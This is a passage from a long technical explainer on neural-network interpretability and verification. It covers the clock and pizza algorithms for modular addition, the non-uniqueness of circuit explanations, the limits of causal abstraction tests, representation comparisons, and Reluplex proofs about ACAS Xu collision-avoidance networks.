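### Telling the clock from the pizza

Zhong and colleagues attributed the difference in method to attention. In an ordinary transformer, attention uses the inputs to determine how much of each one to pass on, which makes a form of multiplication possible. In one of their two main networks, they fixed these amounts, so the attention layer could only add.

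They compared the networks with two measures. *Gradient symmetricity* is how similarly a score responds to small changes in the two input points. It should be close to 100 percent for the pizza, where only the midpoint matters. In the clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other one is. *Distance irrelevance* compares how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b with how much it varies overall. A low value means that the score depends heavily on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts. The last row gives accuracy after the researchers removed all but three circles from the embedding:

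| Measure | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

"The Clock and the Pizza" reports that when only one circle was kept in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula for 75 percent. The paper also describes many networks trained with attention partly fixed. As attention became freer, the measures switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched only when attention was freer still.

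This comparison covers only a minority of the networks. The embeddings met the researchers' standard for a circle in 34 percent of the one-layer transformers and in 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The standard required each of the embedding's four main components to follow a single wave, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one component would fail. Many of the rejected networks may therefore still have used waves. In some, however, the numbers lay roughly along a line, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later study.

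He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the pizza algorithm's weakness in an even simpler network, with no attention and one hidden layer. When they replaced its activation function after training, the network still got every sum right with the absolute value or the square, but its accuracy fell to chance with functions such as x³ that are negative for negative inputs. The network therefore needed only the kind of operation that the pizza algorithm requires.

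They also calculated the scores an idealized version of the network would produce by combining the outputs of all its units. The right answer scores highest, but two false peaks about half as high appear at twice the first number, a, and twice the second, b. For 9 + 7 modulo 23, the correct peak is at 16 and the false peaks are at 18 and 14. The false peaks come from the factor that depends on a − b. They don't affect accuracy once the scores are large enough, so checking answers wouldn't reveal them.

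### One template for both methods

The clock and pizza algorithms seemed to be evidence against the *universality hypothesis*, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar internal solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, argues that both are versions of a single, more general algorithm, which they call the *approximate Chinese remainder theorem*.

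The exact theorem splits a sum into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, one can find 9 + 7 on a 12-hour clock from remainders alone. When divided by 3, the two numbers leave remainders of 0 and 1, so the answer must leave 1, which allows 1, 4, 7 or 10. When divided by 4, they leave 1 and 3, which add up to 4, so the answer must leave 0, which allows 0, 4 or 8. Only 4 is on both lists, so the answer is 4. Sets such as {1, 4, 7, 10}, whose members all leave the same remainder, are called *cosets*.

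The circles already do something similar. At frequency 4, consecutive hours are 120 degrees apart, so 1, 4, 7 and 10 all fall on one point. A unit that responds to this point therefore responds to the whole coset. The theorem gives no such split for a prime modulus. With a modulus of 13, frequency 4 puts the same four numbers on four neighbouring points about 28 degrees apart. A unit that responds to one of them also responds to the others, but less strongly. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an *approximate coset*. In their account, each unit narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and combining units at different frequencies leaves one candidate that fits them all.

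They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network uses m random frequencies with equal weight, so that the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, it beats every other answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For a 90 percent chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the top score, six frequencies are enough with a modulus of 113, and 13 are enough with a modulus of a million. The number of frequencies that trained networks used also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli.

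The researchers tested the account on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, under many training settings. They replaced each unit with a wave fitted to it, which left accuracy unchanged in most settings. In the first layer, a sum of one wave in a and one in b was enough. Later layers of the transformers also required waves in a + b. With a modulus of 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce those cosets, though they often learned only one such frequency alongside several others.

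Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding use nearly all the available frequencies, as He and colleagues also found. Adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a handful. The formula shows that a handful is enough, but why the designs differ remains unexplained.

McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections that programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is fair. The template would exclude a network that added the numbers in the ordinary way and subtracted the modulus when the total was too large, but it leaves open whether a network multiplies coordinates or averages points, which is the difference between the clock and the pizza.

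### Does the clock exist?

In December 2025, some of the same researchers made a stronger claim about that disagreement. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that transformers use the pizza's representation whether their attention is fixed or learned, and that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

They group the units that share a frequency and study the shape their inputs trace over all pairs of numbers. If each unit receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, the phases of the two waves determine the shape. When the phases always match, the units contain only the sum of the two points, and the possible sums fill a disc, which is the pizza. When the phases are independent, both points can be recovered, and the shape is a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut. The clock would produce a circle at this stage.

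The researchers downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a clock and found a disc in it. Two directions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the group of units they examined. Among hundreds of newly trained networks, transformers of both kinds mostly produced discs in the first layer. A simpler network that received the two points side by side, instead of added together, produced a torus.

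Their theorem alone does not rule out the clock, because it assumes that each unit receives separate waves in a and b, which already excludes the wave in a + b that the clock delivers. The case against the clock therefore depends on how well this assumption fits trained networks. It fits most first-layer units very well, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that with learned attention a few units also receive a wave in a + b. They describe attention as a weak source of the multiplication that the clock requires.

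The study also describes the two kinds of transformer as "very close to each other under all metrics", but its own figures show a large difference on one metric. It compares networks by the distance between their distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. For the location of each unit's strongest response, the two transformers are 0.03 apart, compared with 0.29 for the two simpler designs. For gradient symmetricity, the transformers are 0.78 apart, which the study's table labels a very strong difference. A fairer reading is that they share the shape of the first layer but differ in how their scores respond to the inputs.

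The earlier evidence for the clock can be reconciled with this. Nanda and colleagues found products of waves in the hidden units, but they looked at activations after the activation function, while the later studies looked at the sums that go into it. An activation function can itself create products from a sum of two waves, so both findings can be right, with most of the multiplication happening one step later than the clock account suggests. Nanda and colleagues also found that two of the four attention heads approximately computed products, which is consistent with attention making a smaller contribution.

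The scores can also be misleading. Yip and colleagues note that the scores of supposed pizza networks are closer to the clock formula than to the pizza formula. They attribute this to secondary circles at twice each main frequency, where points that are opposite on the main circle coincide. Zhong and colleagues got their 99 percent fit for the pizza formula after cutting the network down to one circle, which also removed the correction from the secondary circles.

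### When two networks use the same algorithm

Researchers had the complete addition table from the start, but it specifies only what a network computes, which is Marr's computational level, and not how. They therefore could not use it to settle any of these questions. Whether two networks count as using the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

Most of these networks use waves at several frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* reports the same for a network that reads the numbers one at a time, and found that intervening on the network's frequencies affected its accuracy.

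*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the idea of adding angles to other operations, including combining permutations. Researchers have since proposed rival explanations of how networks combine permutations.

Networks with the same design still differ in their details. Which frequencies a network uses depends partly on its random starting weights. Work by He and colleagues shows that several frequencies compete within each unit, and that the one with the strongest start and the best-matched phases tends to dominate. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) describes an exception, in which training does not lead a single unit to one frequency. The shape of the waves also varies. Swaroop's networks learned input weights that jump between two values, whereas earlier studies found smooth waves. These square waves also gave slightly better accuracy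 than smooth ones in networks that Swaroop built by hand with the most common activation function.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) distinguish the algorithm from the *circuit*, the way the network's units carry it out. They trained networks on sums modulo 31 with different training rules. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier method, but the number of units used varied. With a standard rule, the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer took part. When they gave every unit an equally strong learning signal, this rose to about 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent.

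Their checks ruled out the pizza, but the networks may have learned a torus rather than a clock. These networks received the two numbers side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus in networks with that arrangement. Distance irrelevance was designed to distinguish clocks from pizzas, and it can't distinguish a torus from a clock because both score high.

The finer descriptions help predict what a network will do after a change. Knowing the frequencies is enough to predict that removing one will do damage. Knowing that a network averages points also helps predict that, when few circles remain, sums of two numbers nearly opposite each other will fail first. The number of active units matters for other changes. When Sager and colleagues deleted units at random, networks that spread the work across many units still worked better than those that concentrated it. The more concentrated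 networks learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using units they had barely used for addition.

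## If the outputs match everywhere, must the insides match too?

The clock and pizza methods can both get every sum right, so the answers alone can't show which one a network uses. A much smaller function raises the same problem. The *exclusive or* (XOR) of two yes/no inputs, a and b, is true when exactly one of them is true. Here are two formulas for it:

(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

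The table gives the intermediate results of both formulas, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas agree in the last column but share no intermediate results. Even so, looking for these results among a trained network's activations may not settle which formula it uses, because the same network can appear to use either one.

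### Counting the explanations of one small network

Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to explanations of networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. They trained a small network on XOR, with two hidden layers of three units each, so that a program could try a very large share of the possible explanations. They searched in two different orders.

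One way to explain a network is to find a circuit that does the computation, then work out what each unit in it does. The program tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. It then tried to label each unit in a circuit with a logic gate, such as "or", that fitted both the unit's activations and the labels of the units feeding into it. Each circuit had 536 consistent labellings on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

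One reason for the large number is that an activation can take many values, while a gate's output can take only two. Suppose a unit adds the inputs a and b, so its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 in the four cases. With a cut-off between 0 and 1, the unit computes "a or b". With a cut-off between 1 and 2, it computes "a and b", and nothing about the unit itself favours either reading.

The other order starts with the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 XOR formulas, built from "and", "or" and "not", that a network of this depth could carry out. They tried two of them on this network, looking for groups of units that could represent the intermediate results. They found 159 mappings, some for each formula, that passed an intervention test (explained below) without error.

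Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with formulas. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

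These totals overstate the disagreement. Two circuits that differ by one unneeded connection count as separate explanations, and so do two placements of the same formula. Some of the circuits may also be real duplicates, since a network can have redundant parts that compute the same answer. The perfect scores for two different formulas are harder to explain away, because the test that produced them is supposed to show which algorithm a network carries out.

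### Causal abstraction on a small example

The test comes from the theory of *causal abstraction*, which defines when a simple algorithm is a correct summary of a more complicated system. Roughly, there must be a mapping from the network's internals to the algorithm's variables, under which changing something in the network has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as follows (with the letters adapted here):

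τ(Run(N after i)) = Run(A after ω(i))

N is the network, A is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps i to the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. "Run" means letting the computation finish and recording every value.

Their example is an algorithm that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and makes three comparisons:

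- P is yes if the first and second inputs are equal.
- Q is yes if the third and fourth inputs are equal.
- The answer is yes if P and Q are the same.

Geiger and colleagues also built a network by hand that does this, described here in slightly simplified form. Its four hidden units compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, with negative results replaced by zero. The later layers add up the first two units and the last two separately, then output the absolute difference between the sums. An output of 0 means yes. Under the proposed mapping, the first two units stand for P, which is yes when both are 0, and the last two stand for Q in the same way.

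The test uses two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run both systems on the base, 1, 1, 0, 1. In the algorithm, P is yes and Q is no, so the answer is no. The hidden units are 0, 0, 0, 1, and the output is 1, which also means no.
2. Run both on the source, 1, 0, 0, 0. Now P is no and Q is yes, so the answer is again no. The hidden units are 1, 0, 0, 0.
3. Return to the base run of the algorithm and replace P with its value from the source. P and Q are now both no, so the answer becomes yes.
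4. Return to the base run of the network and copy in the first two hidden units from the source. The units are now 1, 0, 0, 1, the two sums are equal, and the output is 0, which means yes.

Both systems answer yes. Since the answer was no for both inputs, the yes can't have been copied from either run. Researchers repeat this test with many pairs of inputs and report the share on which the systems agree, called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Here, the systems agree on all 256 pairs for P.

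The test can distinguish algorithms with identical outputs. For example, an alternative algorithm could compare the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, then compare the two results. It gives the same answer as the original for all 16 input combinations, because both output yes exactly when the number of ones is even. But the combinations 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both leave all four hidden units at zero, and the first input equals the third only in the first case. The hidden layer therefore cannot represent the result of the alternative's first comparison.

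### When the mapping does the work

The test becomes much weaker if any mapping is allowed. Geiger and colleagues describe another system for the same task that works out the final answer in a single step and also computes P, but never uses P. A mapping can still define Q in this system as "P equals the answer", which always gives the right value. Under this mapping, changing P while holding Q fixed means changing the stored answer too. The output then responds exactly as it would in the three-step algorithm, even though P had no effect on it in the original system.

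Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a suitable mapping nearly always exists. Their theorem covers interventions that copy values from runs on other inputs, as in the example, and makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps complete information about the input.
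- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

If these assumptions hold, then for any algorithm that performs the task, some mapping lets the network pass the test perfectly. A layer with complete information reveals exactly which input the network is processing, so a complicated enough mapping can compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention and set the activations to produce that output. The test could rule out the rival algorithm for the hand-built network only because that network breaks the second assumption.

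The researchers also looked for such mappings in practice, training linear and more flexible nonlinear ones on a version of the four-input comparison task. The linear mappings scored much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the comparisons are easier to find early in the network. But the nonlinear mappings scored almost perfectly at all layers, and they even reached more than 80 percent on an untrained network with random weights.

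They got a similar result with Pythia, a family of language models. The task was to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet nonlinear mappings could align them with an algorithm for it. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes a network that performs the task.

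Restricting the mapping to linear functions helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample with two language models that behave identically. The original model correctly makes a verb singular or plural to match its subject. The copy has one extra unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. However, a linear mapping can blend this unit with the activations that control the verb. Copying the blended quantity from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", so the copy passes as a model in which gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. They also found such spurious features in existing models on two tasks, verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more general than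 rotations.

The usual reply is that researchers must restrict the mapping and justify the restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear mappings when researchers have independent reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging mappings by how well they generalize and predict. One of the Pythia experiments supports this, because the nonlinear mapping scored badly when the test sentences used names that were absent from training.

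How researchers find the mapping also matters. In the experiments above, they trained it to make the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's, so the mapping could learn part of the task. The Othello interventions avoided this problem because the probes behind them had learned nothing about legal moves.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable. Establishing this requires an additional condition that assigns each variable a separate part of the network.

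### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

It may be easier to test whether two networks use the same algorithm than to show that a network uses a particular one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that doesn't require a description of the algorithm. They start from the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other.

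Their procedure makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. It draws two variants of network A and one of network B, and checks whether the two A variants have more similar activations to each other than to the B variant. It then does the same with the roles reversed. If s is the number of times the answer is yes over n rounds, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

When the networks share an algorithm, each check should come out yes about half the time. With two checks per round, s/n and the score are then both about 1. When the algorithms differ, variants of the same network should always be closer, so s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

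Sun and Toneva tested the score on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, directly into the weights of transformers and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

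Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why.

The test relies on knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant, and for the language models this knowledge came from the earlier studies. It measures similarity by how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's, so two networks that stored the same information in forms no linear function could relate would probably count as different. The test therefore also needs an assumption about how networks store information, though a mapping can't create a false match by learning to produce the right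 outputs.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares the insides of two networks directly, whereas the examples so far compare explanations. Both networks draw pictures. Each takes the position of a pixel (its two coordinates and its distance from the centre) and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture of all its outputs at once. Drawing a hidden unit's activation at each position gives a similar picture for that unit.

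The reference networks come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures and chose the ones they liked, and a program then altered the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. The networks started small and grew, because the program could add units and connections as well as change weights. Visitors could also continue from pictures that others had published, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

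Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that does exactly the same computation. They then gave a second network the same layers and activation functions but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights to reduce the loss. After 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels, its picture looked the same as the original.

The hidden units of the two networks look very different. The evolved network shows left-right symmetry from the early layers onward, and some of its units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes or the mouth. It has only 24 distinct activation patterns. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the output layer, and many units show fine, irregular patterns that look little like a skull.

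The researchers call the trained network's organization a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be a single piece of information, such as the shape shared by both halves of the skull. It is entangled because features that could be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*.

To test whether the difference has consequences, the researchers ran *weight sweeps*, varying one weight over a range of values and redrawing the picture each time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink, while the rest of the face stayed intact. In an evolved network that draws an apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, most sweeps distorted the whole picture and broke its symmetry. The published examples are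 a selection, but the researchers also released all the sweeps.

They considered whether the trained network might be as orderly as the evolved one when described by combinations of units instead of single units. It looked only slightly tidier when they examined the combinations that account for most of the variation. They also changed weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the units are described. This still distorted the trained network's skull and still produced meaningful changes in the evolved one. Networks trained with the most common activation function also had irregular units.

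This is good evidence that two networks can agree on their outputs while differing greatly inside, but weaker evidence that gradient descent generally produces poor representations. The detailed comparison covers three pictures, and each network was trained on only one, so the training didn't reward finding what different skulls have in common. Training on one skull also doesn't favor storing its halves together, as long as the network gets both right. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls as a future experiment.

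The reference is also unusual. People chose the pictures, and people tend to like symmetry and recognizable objects. They also judged each network by its offspring, which were copies with altered weights, so a network had an advantage if small changes to it produced other attractive pictures. A weight sweep makes much the same kind of change, so the evolved networks had in effect been selected for doing well on this test, while the others were trained only to produce the right colours. The difference between them is real, but this selection probably explains part of it.

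### Training for regular activations

A year after the skull comparison, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to get more orderly representations from gradient descent. They add a second network, which they call a *unified factored organizer* (UFO). It squeezes the main network's activations through a bottleneck of a few numbers and tries to reconstruct them. The main network then trains on a combined loss:

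total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty pushes the main network towards them. The second network learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise, it might adapt to the irregular ones, and the penalty would no longer push the main network to change them.

On the Picbreeder picture of a butterfly, the penalty made the hidden units more symmetrical, and they showed more of the butterfly's main shape. The results varied with the random starting weights. The two networks shown as successes drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the ordinarily trained network did, so their outputs were close to that network's but not identical.

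The researchers also measured the effect on grokking. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97 and recorded when it first got at least 99 percent of the other half right. They tried four versions of the penalty, with eight runs each:

| What the second network compresses | Median steps with weight decay | Runs that grokked | Median steps without weight decay | Runs that grokked |
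|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 8 of 8 | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 8 of 8 | 16,000 | 8 of 8 |
| A layer's hidden units on one problem | 31,000 | 8 of 8 | 66,000 | 8 of 8 |
| One hidden unit across problems | 48,000 | 7 of 8 | – | 1 of 8 |
| *No penalty* | 98,000 | 8 of 8 | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |

The best version was about 12 times faster than weight decay alone, and about 114 times faster than ordinary training when neither used weight decay. These figures count the main network's training steps and leave out the computation for the second network. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the penalty by trial and error but kept weight decay at one value, so a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap.

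Part of the speed-up seems to come from compression of any kind. When the second network was left at its random starting weights, the versions that compressed whole layers were still 2.4 and 3 times faster than weight decay alone. The version that compressed single attention weights did much worse with this untrained network, and only one run in eight grokked within the limit. So a learned measure of regularity does help, at least for attention.

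In the grokking result, the networks' outputs still differ because one has learned to solve unseen problems and the other hasn't yet. The result supports the view that regular activations help a network generalize, but it doesn't test whether two networks that already solve every problem will differ later.

### When inner differences matter

For a fixed function on a closed domain, such as XOR or the rule for the office door, differences inside the network don't matter in practice once someone has checked every input. Méloux and colleagues note that one can pragmatically accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

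Differences inside two networks start to matter when people use them on inputs outside the original set. Suppose one network solves the four-input task by comparing pairs, like the hand-built one, and another adds up the inputs and checks whether the total is even. They agree on all 16 original inputs. But if the first input is 2 and the others are 0, the pair network outputs 2, which means no, while the adding network finds an even total and outputs yes. The original task doesn't define the right answer for such inputs, but anyone who uses them will get different results from the two networks.

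Internal differences also matter for new tasks. If the new task is to report whether the first two inputs are equal, the pair network already has the answer in two of its hidden units, while the counting network has only the total. If the task is to report whether more than two inputs are 1, the counting network has the advantage. Which network is better organized depends on the new task, so it is hard to recognize a good representation by its tidiness alone. The skull's mouth and eyes, for example, are useful units because people are likely to want skulls with different mouths and eyes.

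Kumar and colleagues argue that fractured representations make networks worse at generalizing, creative work and continued learning, and that large language models may have the same fault. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese in the same numbers. This suggests that the model didn't have a single procedure for adding. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but its better outputs can't show whether it has a unified procedure or separate ones with better coverage, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

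A more direct test would train two networks with the same outputs on a second task and compare how fast they learn it. Neither the skull comparison nor the work on UFOs did this. The experiment in which networks trained on modular addition were then trained on subtraction came closer, but those networks had also differed slightly in their accuracy on addition.

It can be hard to tell whether a domain is closed. The skull networks accept any coordinates, including positions between pixels, but the trained network learned the colours only on a 256 by 256 grid. Redrawing the skull at a higher resolution gives both networks inputs that were not part of the training. The evolved network also defines the right colour at those points, so it can still serve as the reference there, but no finite grid would cover every position between the pixels.

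## Can agreement with the reference be proved for every input?

When a domain is too large to check in full, testers usually draw inputs at random. Suppose a network gets all n random tests right. If its error rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is at most about 3/n. After 300 correct answers the bound is 1 percent, and after 3 million it is one in a million.

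The bound holds only if each kind of input stays as frequent as it was in the test. The card-only network for the office door was wrong on 1 percent of visits. A bound of 1 percent does not rule out that network, and the network has a 37 percent chance of making no mistakes on 100 random visits. A thief with a stolen card would come at night when nobody is on duty, and the network would open the door every time.

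Adding tests is a slow way to find errors on rare inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) mention in *Reluplex* that earlier certification of collision-avoidance systems included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a network made no errors in that many encounters, the bound on its error rate would be two per million. But if the network always failed on a kind of encounter that occurs once in ten million, there would be an 86 percent chance that the test never included one. Dedicated test sets include rare cases on purpose, but only for conditions the tester already knows about.

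Checking every input removes the uncertainty. This was easy for the 1,024 tort cases and the 12,769 sums modulo 113, but an ACAS Xu network receives five continuous quantities. A grid with 1,000 values for each would have 10¹⁵ points, and the network could still give a wrong advisory for an input between two of them.

### Searching for a counterexample

Formal verification checks a whole region of inputs at once. The user specifies the region and a condition that the outputs must meet there. A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. If it finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. If it proves that none exists, the condition holds for every input in the region, even if there are infinitely many.

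A network with one input x and two hidden units is enough to show the method. The first unit computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum, which equals |x|. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1 and that the output must never exceed 1.

The verifier starts by passing the bounds on the input through the network layer by layer. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the condition, because the bounds allow both units to be 1 at once, which no input can cause. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit is 0, and if x is negative, the first unit is 0. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof. If the limit had been 0.9, the search would have found a counterexample such as x = 0.95.

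Every hidden unit may need a split of this kind, so 300 units could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-complete, so the worst cases are likely to be very slow. Their verifier, Reluplex, avoids most of the splits. It treats the values before and after each unit's activation function as separate variables. The other constraints are linear, so the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, can handle them. Reluplex then repairs units whose two values don't match the activation function, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It often needed to split on only about 10 percent of the units. Reluplex solved each of eight simple test properties in at most 93 seconds, while none of the five general-purpose solvers solved more than three within four hours.

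Sebastian Thrun used bounds to prove statements about networks in 1994, with a method described in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. To prove a rule of the form "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the answer is yes", a program assumes the answer is no, narrows the possible range of every unit forwards and backwards through the network, and looks for a contradiction.

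Thrun applied this to a network that had learned to calculate the position of a robot arm from the angles of its joints. A position was safe if the tip of the arm stayed above the table. One rule with only two conditions, an angle of at most 90.5 degrees at the second joint and at most 27.3 degrees at the third, covered 17.1 percent of all configurations. The rules became very narrow close to the border between safe and unsafe positions, and 10,000 rules covered only 84.4 percent of configurations. The rules were proved for the network, so they could be false for the arm if the network had learned its geometry badly.

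### What Reluplex proved about the collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested a set of 45 ACAS Xu networks that together replace the lookup table. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should have, four for most of the networks and six for one network each:

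| Property | Networks proved | Networks refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "no action" stays below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "no action" never gets the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "no action" (two versions) | 42 for each | 0 | 0 |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | 0 | 0 |
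| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network advises "no action" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three other properties | 1 for each | 0 | 0 |

Some of these proofs were slow. Proving the first property for 41 networks took four and a half days of computing, and proving one of the single-network properties took 50 hours.

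The counterexample to the "weak left" property was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 refutations of the second property arose because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so "no action" can come last even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable. The property had been a person's guess about how the system should behave, and it was too strict.

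Even if all ten properties had held, that would have shown much less than full agreement with the table. A network that never advises "no action" when an intruder is directly ahead can still turn the wrong way. Boniol and colleagues found many disagreements when they compared ACAS Xu networks with the tables point by point, so full agreement cannot be proved for those networks. A verifier could at best map the regions where network and table agree.

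Agreement with the table would not make the aircraft safe if the table gave bad advice. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work that looked for regions where an ACAS X table cannot lead to a collision.

These proofs also depend on the verifier being correct. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, and although it checks the accumulated error as it runs, Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee that its results are correct. Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. The annual competition for verifiers awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). One of its benchmarks consists entirely of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so any tool that claims to have proved one of them probably has a bug.

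### How far verifiers scale

The ACAS Xu networks have become a standard benchmark. The 2025 competition gave each tool 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems, some of which had originally taken days to solve or had been left unsolved. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds and splits, as in the |x| example, but it calculates much tighter bounds and runs on graphics processors.

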